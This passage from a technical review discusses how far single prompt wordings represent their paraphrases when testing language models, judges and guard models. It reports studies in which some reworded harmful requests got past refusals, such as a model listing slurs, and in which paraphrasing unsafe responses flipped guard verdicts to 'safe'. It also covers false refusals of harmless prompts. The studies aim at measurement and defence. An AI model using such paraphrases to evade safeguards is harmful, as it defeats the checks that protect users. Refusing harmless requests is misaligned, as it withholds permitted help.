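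A small difference can also mean that the judge is unreliable. DeepSeek V4 Flash repeated its coherence rating on only 67.0% of identical prompts and 61.6% of reworded ones. Rewording seems to lower agreement by just five points, but a third of the judge's ratings already change by chance, which leaves little room for agreement to fall further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded every result with less than 90% agreement on identical prompts. Including those results lowers the average effect on coherence from 18.1 to 15.8 points but doesn't change their conclusions.

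The validity of these rewordings is less certain. An automatic audit confirmed that both instructions in each pair call for the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question, but nobody independently checked whether the 40 pairs call for the same judgement. The concern is practical because Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which one factual instruction had swapped the meaning of the answers and inflated every judge's disagreement. Coherence ratings are especially open to doubt, because a slightly different instruction may move the line between a 3 and a 4 without the judge making a mistake. However, coherence still had the largest effect when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five grades to two.

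In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied the role of chance by having two small OpenAI models judge pairs of responses to 29 tasks, 50 times for each pair. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and on one task 56% did. Some of this variation may not be sampling noise, because the order of the two responses varied at random between runs and one judge tended to favour whichever came first. When sampling randomness was minimised, the average fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other.

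Yagubyan also tried a second version of the instructions on ten of the tasks, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. His estimates of how quickly a majority settles suggest that chance alone would change about one verdict. But the new version also told the judge to proceed step by step, so the changes can't be attributed to paraphrase alone.

None of this weakens Hua and colleagues' argument about scoring much. Their judge only compared each response with a known correct answer, which is easier than rating coherence, and it received nearly the same instructions throughout. On ARC-Challenge, a second judge produced almost identical results, and human annotators closely agreed with the judge on samples from all six benchmarks.

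The problem is more serious when there is no correct answer to compare with, such as when a judge decides whether medical advice is safe or a response is helpful. Suppose a tester measures a failure rate of 1%, and rewording the judge's instructions can change up to 6% of its verdicts. The measured rate could then fall to zero or rise as high as 7% without any change in the model under test.

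## Does a model that refuses one wording refuse the others?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and test them on benchmarks, most of which contain only one wording of each request. A developer who reports a 95% refusal rate usually means that the model refuses 95% of the requests, however a user phrases them. This treats all the wordings of a request as a homogeneous class, in which one refusal can stand for the rest. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, found that testing a single standard wording makes models look safer than they are.

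Some scores cover an even broader class of inputs. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) warns that the overall score of HELM Safety, a suite of safety benchmarks, combines distinct kinds of harmful behaviour. Two models with similar scores may therefore refuse quite different requests.

### Contradictory refusals of harmless requests

Models also refuse some harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Suppose a tester writes ten harmless questions in six wordings each, and two models each refuse 6 of the 60 prompts. One model refuses all six wordings of a single question, and the other refuses one wording of each of six questions. Both have a false-refusal rate of 10%, but only the second model refuses some wordings of a question and answers others.

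In *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and colleagues (2025) call such contradictions "semantic confusion". They took 2,000 prompts from three benchmarks and generated five rewordings of each. They ran nine language models on the resulting 10,724 prompts with random sampling switched off, and counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't".

Their main measure, the Confusion Index, starts from a refused prompt r and finds the five accepted prompts closest to it in meaning. Each accepted prompt a gets a score:

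score(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast.

Drift is the distance between the model's internal representations of the tokens in the two prompts. Probability shift is the difference between the probabilities the model gives those tokens. Perplexity contrast compares how well the model predicts the text of each prompt as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 1. The index for r is the average of the five scores.

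Suppose a model refuses "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" but answers these five rewordings. The values are invented.

| Accepted wording | Drift | Probability shift | Perplexity contrast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I stop a frozen process on my laptop? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| How do I end a frozen process on my laptop? | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| How can I close a program that has frozen? | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
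| What should I do to shut down a stuck process? | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| A process has hung on my laptop. How do I stop it? | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

The index is 2.64 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.53, below the 0.75 at which Anonto and colleagues treat a refusal as severely confused. The first rewording differs from the refused prompt by a single word, so it is one of the clearest contradictions in the table, yet it adds the least to the index. The index measures how differently the model processes a refused prompt and its accepted neighbours, not how often the model contradicts itself. The neighbours can also come from other groups of paraphrases, so a prompt gets an index even if the model refused every other wording of the same question.

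The results still show how little the false-refusal rate reveals. The first two models in this table refused almost the same number of prompts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Average index | Refusals with an index of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 499 (4.7%) | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 500 (4.7%) | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 409 (3.8%) | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6,670 (62.2%) | 0.749 | 50.1% |

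The last column exaggerates the differences between models. The average indices for all nine models lie between 0.67 and 0.754, and the threshold is near the top of that range, so a small rise in the average pushes many refusals over it. The share of paraphrase groups that contain both a refusal and an acceptance would be a simpler and more direct measure of homogeneity.

Anonto and colleagues relied on software to check that the rewordings kept the original intent and stayed harmless. They required a similarity in meaning of at least 0.60, a loose standard given that identical sentences score 1. They also kept only rewordings to which automatic classifiers gave a middling safety score, between 0.30 and 0.70. Because the classifiers didn't rate these prompts as clearly harmless, some of the refusals may be defensible.

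Sometimes a rewording hardly changes the overall result. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refuse more requests when the prompt includes a statement that a lawyer or a supreme court is asking. Paraphrasing that statement changed the number of refusals by a Llama model by only one in 200. For another model, Apertus, the paraphrase raised refusals of the lawyer's requests from 34 to 57, but both figures were far above the number without the statement. The direction of the effect seems stable, although individual answers can change even when the totals are similar.

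### From a published claim to a family of tests

Metamorphic testing compares the outputs for related inputs, so testers can use it when they have no expected output for each input. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests on three language models and warns that transforming an input can accidentally change its meaning.

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to harmful requests. Their specifications were system cards, in which developers describe a model's behaviour and test results. Three researchers decided whether each safety claim in a card could be tested with prompts. They then searched SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, for prompts that test the claim, and decided whether the claim implies that the model should refuse them. Software reworded the prompts. If a model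 refused the original but complied with a rewording, the researchers checked whether the rewording had kept the harmful intent and whether the response gave the help requested.

The cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 contained 56 claims about self-harm, violence and discrimination. Prompts could test 29 of them, and SORRY-Bench had suitable prompts for 17 of those. Refusal was the right behaviour to look for in 11 of the 29, and SORRY-Bench had suitable prompts for 9 of those 11.

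Moshood and colleagues gave both models 97 original prompts and 1,836 rewordings. Opus 4.8 refused 94 of the originals and GPT-5.5 refused 93. Three automated judges voted on every response and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original and complied with a rewording. The researchers reviewed them all:

| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| Rewording lost the harmful intent | 159 |
| No agreement about the intent | 18 |
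| Response did not really comply | 94 |
| Unclear whether the response complied | 22 |
| Same intent, and the model complied | 19 |

The 19 confirmed failures came from 11 (6.6%) of the 167 pairs of a model and a request it had first refused. Each pair had about 20 rewordings on average, and about 0.6% of all rewordings led to a confirmed failure. By this count, a refusal of the original was a fairly good guide to how the model would respond to the other wordings tried. The true number of failures may be higher, because the judges may have missed some and 40 cases remained unresolved. Even if all 40 were failures, the total would be 59, less than a fifth of what the automated judges reported.

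Chance explains only some of the flagged cases. When Moshood and colleagues ran the flagged rewordings four more times, the judges again labelled about 80% of the responses compliant. They did not rerun the original wordings, so a few of those refusals may have been due to chance.

Lost intent matters more. Of the flagged rewordings, 28% kept the harmful intent, compared with 89% in a separate sample of 150 rewordings. If that sample is representative, the judges flagged roughly 3% of the rewordings that kept the intent and over 40% of those that lost it. A model that refuses a harmful request and answers a harmless one is behaving correctly, so a search for changed decisions will tend to collect rewordings that changed the request's meaning, even if most of the test set is sound.

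The Opus 4.8 system card reports that, on a benchmark for social bias, the model sometimes declines to answer questions that it has enough information to answer, which makes it less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues matched this claim to a prompt asking for racial slurs, which Opus 4.8 refused. When a variant asked about a different ethnic group, the model provided a list and presented it as potentially useful for education or content moderation. It complied again in four further runs.

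Moshood and colleagues count this as a counterexample to the claim. But the variant could also be a question about the abuse people face, which a moderator might reasonably ask. The claim is about answers on a particular benchmark, and a list of slurs is a different kind of output. The researchers agreed only moderately about which claims imply a refusal, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

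They found counterexamples to six of the nine claims they could test this way. A counterexample refutes a developer's claim that the model always refuses, but not a claim that it usually does.

### Guard models

Many systems add a guard model, a second model that rates text for safety and can block it. A guard model should give a response the same rating however it is phrased. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on six open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each model scores a response from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means "safe". One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, so it would class the second refusal as unsafe.

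Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase a set of responses, then measured how often each of six guard models gave at least one paraphrase the opposite label from the original. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models.

| Score of the original response | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | 36% | 75% |
| Ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) | 24% | 83% |
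| Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) | 0.06% | 0.80% |

Flips in the middle row are unsurprising, because a small change in the score can push it across 0.5. The top row is more worrying, because a guard model that confidently rejects a harmful response often accepts some paraphrase of it. Its verdict on one wording is therefore weak evidence of its verdicts on the others. "Safe" verdicts were much more stable. Percentages such as 75.00% and 35.71% suggest that some of the unsafe groups contained few responses, so the exact figures in the top row may not be reliable.

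Faulty paraphrases may also explain part of the effect. The 4-billion-parameter model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the meaning. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to about 92%, but the model then accepted only 7% of the good pairs. In one example, a guard model's score rose from 0.21 for "Don't let anyone in" to 0.90 for "Prevent any unauthorized access". The second sentence allows authorised people in, so a different score may be right.

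To reduce this problem, Pinneri and Louizos also used two sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases that people had written and checked, one for declining to answer and one for agreeing with a user. Scores varied within these sets too, which suggests that the guard models react to phrasing itself. They also trained the guard models to be more consistent.

### When a different decision is correct

It can be unclear whether two wordings make the same request. A question about how to find weaknesses in a network could come from its owner or an intruder. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, sorts prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", meaning that they seem legitimate but a detailed answer could help someone cause harm. A classifier assigns these labels from the prompt alone. The paper acknowledges that intent is relatively subjective and that the classifier labels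 some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) test changes in intent separately from changes in wording. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. A good model should help fully with the benign version, give limited help with the dual-use version, and refuse the malicious one or steer it towards something safe. Its responses to all five wordings of the dual-use version should be equally safe.

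On average across 20 models, 53% of the dual-use sets received only safe responses, 21% received only unsafe ones, and 25% received a mixture. Some unsafe responses were mistakes even by the model's own judgement. When Uppaal and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 only the prompt and asked how a model should respond, it often chose limited help or a refusal for prompts it had previously answered unsafely.

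Not all the mixed results are due to wording. Many of the models sampled their answers at the default setting, and a model with the same 5% failure probability on all five wordings would still give a mixed result with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ − 0.05⁵ ≈ 23%.

Chance could therefore explain much of the 25%. It is a less likely explanation for the 21% of sets in which every response was unsafe. A tester could have found those failures with any of the five wordings.

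Four people checked the intent labels in these sets and accepted nearly all of them, including 97.8% of those for dual-use prompts. But they were asked about the three versions of each task, not the four paraphrases, so the evidence that the paraphrases preserved the ambiguity is weaker. Zhou and colleagues used the same language model to check whether their rewordings kept the intent and to judge the responses. In these studies, only Moshood and colleagues had people check every apparent change from refusal to compliance, and the checkers rejected most of those changes.

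Deciding whether a response goes too far is also difficult. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), the correlation between two automated judges was 0.99 for refusals of harmless prompts but only 0.36 for borderline cases of harmful compliance. In the tests by Uppaal and colleagues, the automated grader's harm ratings differed most from people's on dual-use prompts, by an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3. The human raters differed from each other by 0.56 on these prompts, about twice as much as on the benign or malicious ones.

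## Can the classes be made uniform by splitting them or retraining the model?

When a model refuses one wording of a request and complies with another, the two wordings don't belong in the same homogeneous class. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) describes two responses. The tester can split the class to separate the two inputs, or the developer can change the model so that it handles them alike. The paper is about self-driving cars, whose road tests keep turning up unexpected failures, but both options also apply to language models.

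### Equivalent until a test disagrees

Cheng and Yan sort inputs by categories, such as the time of day, each with two or more values. Every input has exactly one value in each category, and inputs with the same value in every category form a class. Their example is a neural network that detects vehicles in front of the car. The categories "time" (day or night) and "vehicle in front" (yes or no) give four classes.

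Let T be the set of inputs that the tester has tried so far, and let e(x) be the verdict on the network's output for x, in this case right or wrong. The network demonstrates believed equivalence if

e(x) = e(y) for all x and y in T that belong to the same class.

This condition covers only the tested inputs in a class, whereas the uniformity hypothesis covers all of them. A tester can therefore always check the condition, but can't use it to predict how the model will handle the next input unless the experts drew up the classes correctly.

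The condition is also easy to satisfy. If T contains one test from each class, no two tests share a class, so no result can violate it. The condition also holds for a class in which the network fails every test. Only a class with several passed tests provides evidence of uniform success. If a language model samples its answers, one pass and one failure in a class don't show that the class isn't uniform, because the same prompt can produce both.

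Suppose the network was right on every tested image in the class "day, vehicle in front", but then fails to detect a white lorry in heavy snow on the road. Cheng and Yan offer two ways to split the class. The tester can divide an existing value, for instance by replacing "vehicle in front" with "white vehicle in front" and "other vehicle in front", or add a category, such as whether it is snowing.

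A split works only if it separates the new image from the tests it contradicts, so splitting "night" into evening and small hours would not help here. Adding a category always works, because in Cheng and Yan's formal definition all the earlier tests get one value of the new category and the new test gets the other. But a category that separated only this image from all the others would also meet the definition, and it would not help on the next snowy day. The tester needs a condition that makes other images fail too, and can't tell from a single image whether the snow, the white paint or the combination caused the failure.

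Cheng and Yan recommend splitting the class if the network is implemented correctly and changing the network if it isn't. When a network misses a lorry in snow, it is hard to tell which case applies. Splitting the class makes the tester's description more accurate, and the manufacturer might then forbid automatic driving in snow, but the network still misses the lorry.

### Testing combinations of conditions

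Real road scenes need many more than two categories, and Cheng and Yan note that the number can easily reach 50. If each category has two values, there are 2⁵⁰ classes, or about 10¹⁵. At a thousand tests a second, testing one input from each class would take more than 35,000 years.

Testers can settle for covering every pair of values, a common form of combinatorial testing. There are 1,225 pairs of categories and four combinations of values for each pair, which makes 4,900 combinations to cover. Each test covers 1,225 of them, one for each pair of categories, so far fewer than 4,900 tests are needed. If every combination of values can occur, nine tests are enough. In the first test, every category takes its first value. In the other eight, each category takes its first value exactly three times, with a different choice of three tests for each category. There are 56 ways to choose three tests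 from eight, which is enough for 50 categories. Any two categories then show all four combinations across the nine tests.

Nine tests obviously reveal little about 10¹⁵ classes. Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that depends on three or more conditions, as a smaller example shows:

| Test | Time | Weather | Vehicle in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | dark |
| 2 | day | snow | white |
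| 3 | night | clear | white |
| 4 | night | snow | dark |

The four tests cover every pair of values, but a network that misses white vehicles only on snowy nights passes them all. Covering every combination of three values would reveal this failure, but for 50 categories it raises the upper limit from 4,900 tests to 156,800.

Splitting a class also undoes some of the coverage. If the tester splits one of the 50 categories, the new value has to appear with both values of each of the other 49, which makes 98 pairs. In the worst case, only the test that prompted the split has the new value. That test covers 49 of the pairs, so the tester may need up to 49 more tests to cover the rest. Any of them may contradict its own class and lead to another split.

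### Does the splitting stop?

Cheng and Yan tried repeated splitting on two small driving networks. One keeps a car in its lane by computing a steering angle from six numbers, including the car's sideways speed and its distance from the middle of the lane. For e(x) they recorded which of five steering categories, from strong left to strong right, the network chose, so "consistent" here means that the network made the same choice, correct or not. Their program began with one interval for each input number and split an interval whenever two tests in the same class led to different choices.

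To avoid cuts that isolate a single point, the program moved in small steps from the new test towards each of the nearest earlier tests until the network's choice changed, then placed the cut at the shortest distance it found. The number of classes in this table is the product of the six interval counts.

| Tests so far | Intervals for the six inputs | Classes | Classes containing a test |
|---|---|---|---|
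| 1,000 | 28, 14, 13, 5, 2, 1 | 50,960 | at most 2.0% |
| 40,000 | 39, 21, 18, 13, 12, 3 | 6,899,256 | at most 0.6% |
| 80,000 | 41, 22, 18, 15, 16, 3 | 11,689,920 | at most 0.7% |

Cheng and Yan point out that cuts become rare. The last 40,000 tests led to only nine, which they attribute to most new tests agreeing with earlier ones. But those nine cuts added 4.8 million classes. By the end, more than 99% of the classes contained no test, and a new test that lands in an empty class has no earlier test to contradict. Actual driving may never reach most of the empty classes, so the tests probably cover realistic inputs better than the last column suggests.

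The classes also depend on the order in which the program considers the six inputs. When Cheng and Yan reversed that order, the first 1,000 tests produced 1, 3, 9, 12, 16 and 3 intervals instead of 28, 14, 13, 5, 2 and 1. Two testers with the same network and data could therefore get quite different classes, and no test would contradict either set.

Six input numbers are very few. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and cutting each pixel's range in half gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. Even these cells would not be uniform. The adversarial digits described earlier differed from the originals by about 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pixels in such images are almost black or almost white, so this change usually leaves them in the same half of the range. Cutting each range into ten parts gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. Further splitting eventually shrinks the cells to the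 tiny neighbourhoods used in proofs of local robustness, which seldom contain a second photograph.

### Cells that are allowed to be mixed

A developer who can't make the cells uniform can still use them to estimate a failure rate. As before, the overall failure rate is Σ wᵢθᵢ, where θᵢ is the failure rate in cell i, but wᵢ is now the probability that an input in actual use falls in that cell. Since θᵢ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the cells don't have to be uniform, only small enough that all the inputs in a cell have the same correct answer. Software can then generate many variants of a labelled image within its cell and count the model's errors without a person labelling each variant.

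Three large classes are enough to show how the sum works. Suppose a camera spends 90% of its time in clear daylight, 9% on clear nights and 1% on snowy nights, and the network fails on 0.1%, 1% and 20% of the images respectively. The failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.38%.

More than half of the failures come from the 1% of images taken on snowy nights. If snowy nights actually make up 3% of use and clear daylight 88%, the failure rate is about twice as high, at 0.78%, although the network hasn't changed.

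The estimate therefore depends heavily on the weights. Wiesbrock and Großmann propose a way to obtain them for systems such as object detectors. Experts first write an ontology, a structured description of what can occur where the system operates, such as people of various ages and heights. Wiesbrock and Großmann then add probabilities to the combinations of properties, so that the tests can reflect how often each occurs. The ontology doesn't specify how finely to divide each property (height could have four ranges or ten), so they use the uniformity hypothesis to decide when the ranges are fine enough.

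But with 10²³⁶ cells, almost none will ever contain a labelled image, so the developer has to assume that an untested cell fails about as often as the tested cells near it. This is weaker than assuming that a whole class succeeds or fails together, but it still requires the model to behave somewhat similarly on tested and untested inputs, and adversarial examples occur among nearby images.

*TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) uses software instead of experts to choose the regions. The program compresses each input into a shorter list of numbers and groups inputs with similar lists into regions. It repeats this with many combinations of methods to produce many possible maps. For each map, it trains a neural network to recognise which region an input belongs to. It then scores the map by how well the network distinguishes the two regions that are hardest to tell apart, and keeps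 the map with the highest score.

De Vita and colleagues evaluated the maps on mutants, which are copies of a network trained with a deliberately inserted fault. Inputs from selected regions, making up 9% of all inputs, exposed the faults with a probability of 100%, compared with 65% for a random selection of the same size. They combined the regions according to the mutants each exposed, so the result mainly shows that failures are concentrated in a few places.

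A recognisable region can still contain both successes and failures. A network may distinguish thick, slanted digits from thin, upright ones, but the classifier under test may classify only some of the slanted ones correctly. De Vita and colleagues intend the map partly for finding regions with high failure rates, a use similar to Hamlet and Taylor's suspicion testing.

### Which wordings will fail?

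To split a class of prompts usefully, the tester must identify a property that separates failing wordings from harmless ones and can be checked before the model answers. Containing a typing error is one such property, and the results for GPT-5.4 suggest that it helps. Such a property is much harder to find for ordinary paraphrases.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside the model. A language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers called hidden states and recalculates them in each layer. Let h be the hidden state for one wording, Δh the difference between it and the hidden state for another wording, and π the probability of the right next token. If Δh is small, then approximately

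|change in log π| ≤ ‖∇ log π‖ × ‖Δh‖,

where the gradient ∇ log π measures how strongly log π responds to changes in h. Two wordings that are close enough together inside the model must therefore give the right token nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates with the same meaning. The language models moved the equivalent prompts further apart, whereas an image classifier they examined for comparison tended to draw pictures of the same category closer together over most of its layers. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last, and the upper limit on the change in log π grew with it.

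A high limit allows a large change but does not predict one. If the right token has a probability of 60%, a limit of 0.1 keeps it between about 54% and 66% for the other wording. A limit of 5 could let it fall to 0.4%, but it might also stay at 60%, because a change in h has little effect unless it points roughly along the gradient. The same was true of random changes to an image's pixels. The formula is also reliable only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu acknowledge that their linear approximation can introduce errors.

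Their comparison of prompt changes is more useful to a tester. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Reordering a template had more effect than replacing one of its words with a synonym. These results support separate classes for misspelt and rearranged prompts, but they don't help the tester choose among ordinary paraphrases.

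Liu and Chu also report that templates usually explain more of the variation in the next token's logit than the questions do. A logit is the score that the model computes for a token before converting it into a probability. A template can raise every token's logit by the same amount without changing any probability, so the finding doesn't show that the template matters more than the question for getting the answer right.

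Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for words associated with stable results. They had a language model write ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions. Two were paraphrases, two contained irrelevant background, two changed the style, two were vaguer and two had typing and layout errors. A second model answered all 132,000 prompts, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with high and steady scores contained more technical terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast".

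Xie and colleagues also found that instructions with higher average scores had a lower standard deviation across their 11 versions. They call this a scaling law, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and the eleventh scores 40 instead of 90, the average falls from 90 to 85.5 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 14.4.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the words themselves make results steadier by building a program that adds technical terms and explicit directions to prompts. The table shows the judge's scores for 2,000 samples per task.

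| Task | Average, original | Average, rewritten | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Converting formats | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |

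The scores became steadier on all six tasks, although the average scores for creative writing and health fell. The rewritten prompts also sometimes ask for something narrower. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list becomes a request for QuickSort, so fewer answers count as right. Rewriting can help a developer who controls the prompt, but it doesn't help a tester predict which variant of an unstable request will fail.

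In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared failing and harmless paraphrases directly. They trained a small model to reword factual questions so that the meaning stayed the same but another model answered wrongly. The first stage of training rewarded varied paraphrases that kept the meaning, and the second rewarded only those that also led to a wrong answer. A language model judged whether the meaning had changed.

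For questions that the answering model had originally got right, the paraphrases that caused failures and the harmless ones overlapped heavily in word count and grammatical depth. Splitting prompts by length or complexity would therefore leave failures in each group. The two kinds of paraphrase differed when Yu and colleagues compared each question together with its answer, but that comparison requires running the model first, and a wrong answer by itself contributes to the difference. Yu and colleagues leave open what makes a particular wording fail.

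The trained generator might still have learned a pattern that nobody has named. Its results on TruthfulQA suggest that it learned a little. Yu and colleagues report how often a paraphrase both kept the meaning and caused an error. Dividing this by the share of paraphrases that kept the meaning gives a rough failure rate among the valid ones:

| Answering model | Untrained generator | After the first stage | After both stages |
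|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 49% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 51% | 50% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 48% | 52% |

These models already failed on about half of the valid paraphrases from an untrained generator. The second stage of training, which rewards wrong answers, raised the failure rate by 4 to 14 points. The generator had received feedback only from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, so whatever it learned carried over to the other two models. But it was still far from separating the wordings that cause failures from those that don't.

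Some templates might simply be bad for every question, in which case the tester could put them in a class of their own. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, measures how far this is true. The local span is the gap between a question's scores under its best and worst templates, averaged over all questions. The global span is the gap between the average scores of the best and worst templates on the whole data set. The interaction fraction is

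1 − global span ÷ local span.

Suppose template A works only for the first of two questions and template B only for the second. Both templates score 50%, so the global span is 0, the local span is 1 and the interaction fraction is 100%. If A works for both questions and B for neither, both spans are 1 and the interaction fraction is 0%.

The fraction averaged 54% across 11 data sets and four models, so more than half of the gap depended on which template was paired with which question. For HellaSwag it was only 15%, so a tester could have found the bad templates there, but it exceeded 70% on two other benchmarks. The fraction was lower in the larger models (53% versus 57% for Llama and 41% versus 66% for Qwen), so splitting by template may work somewhat better for them.

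### Training on many wordings

If nobody can describe the failing wordings in advance, the developer can try to change the model so it fails on fewer of them. In the pricing program, a programmer could correct one number and leave the rest of the code alone. Wiesbrock and Großmann point out that a trained system has no explicit rule to correct, so the developer has to retrain it. Retraining can change the output for any input, so the tester also has to repeat the tests the old model passed.

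The simplest method is to train on several wordings of each example, each made from a different template. Sadrieh found that these templates partly conflict. Each template produces its own gradient, which shows how strongly and in which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, and ordinary training averages these gradients. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gradients from at least two templates pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Averaging reduced the gradients' magnitude by about a fifth.

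Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES first sets the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the remaining values to find the dominant direction, and averages only the values that point that way. This table leaves out the first step and uses invented values:

| Parameter | Template A | Template B | Template C | Ordinary average | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
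| First | +5 | +4 | −3 | +2 | +4.5 |
| Second | +2 | −6 | +1 | −1 | −6 |

One template with a large value outweighs the other two for the second parameter. A related method, Prompt-DARE, drops a random 20% of the values instead of the smallest and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 data sets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. Sadrieh retrained all the parameters of the two small models, which had 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. In these models, both methods nearly halved the variance between templates on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters.

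Halving the variance can mean either fewer failures or more. If answers are simply right or wrong and a model fails a question under a share p of its templates, the variance is p(1 − p). Failing under half of the templates gives a variance of 0.25. Half of that, 0.125, corresponds to failing under about 15% of the templates or about 85%. Sadrieh's main measure excludes questions that a model gets wrong under every template, to avoid rewarding consistent failure. A question that the model gets right under only one template still counts as fairly stable, so readers need the accuracy figures as well as the variance.

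Another approach adds a penalty whenever two wordings of the same example lead to different output probabilities. Sadrieh found that this made the model more consistent on tasks like those in training, but not on new tasks. Simply training on many wordings raised accuracy the most, but did not reliably reduce the variance on individual questions.

Yu and colleagues used the paraphrases from their generator to train Qwen3-8B, then tested it on up to eight new paraphrases of each question. The next table shows the results for paraphrases written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3. The training questions came from SimpleQuestions, while PopQA is a separate collection.

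| Result across the paraphrases | SimpleQuestions, before | After | PopQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Some right, some wrong | 36.3% | 17.6% | 20.4% | 13.9% |
| All wrong | 58.0% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 75.5% |

After training, the share of questions with mixed results fell by half on SimpleQuestions and by a third on PopQA. Most of this was improvement, but on SimpleQuestions about a third of the change came from a net increase in questions the model got wrong in every wording. The classes became more uniform partly because the model lost some correct answers. Yu and colleagues compared the trained model with the original, so some of the improvement may come from practice with this type of question rather than from the varied wording. They describe the experiment as preliminary.

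Consistent mistakes are especially dangerous in a guard model. Pinneri and Louizos trained their guard models to score paraphrases more alike, but making the scores agree doesn't determine what the common score should be. Suppose a guard model gives three paraphrases of a harmful response scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, where anything above 0.5 counts as safe. Training it to give all three the average score, 0.57, would make the class uniform, but the model would now accept the one version it used to reject. Using the lowest score as the target would avoid this but could make the model block more harmless responses.

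The gains also may not extend to kinds of rewording absent from training. Yu and colleagues' model improved on paraphrases from four generators, only one of which had written its training data. Sadrieh's models were tested on new templates as well as new tasks. In both cases, though, the new wordings were fluent, like those in training, whereas users also misspell words and add irrelevant details. Adversarial training helped image classifiers with noise and blur but made them worse on pictures with altered contrast, which is some reason for caution. A developer who trains a model on paraphrases would still have to test it separately on typing errors.

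## How many untested prompts can a set of tested prompts speak for?

Neither splitting classes nor retraining the model reliably produces classes in which one prompt can represent the rest. A tester doesn't need such classes to claim only that the failure rate is low. They can instead draw test prompts at random from a stated distribution, preferably the operational distribution, though the results won't support a claim about any particular untested prompt.

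### What a clean run shows

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently, samples one answer to each, and sees no failures. A model with failure rate θ produces such a clean run with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the run leaves plausible, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − θ) ≈ 3 ÷ θ.

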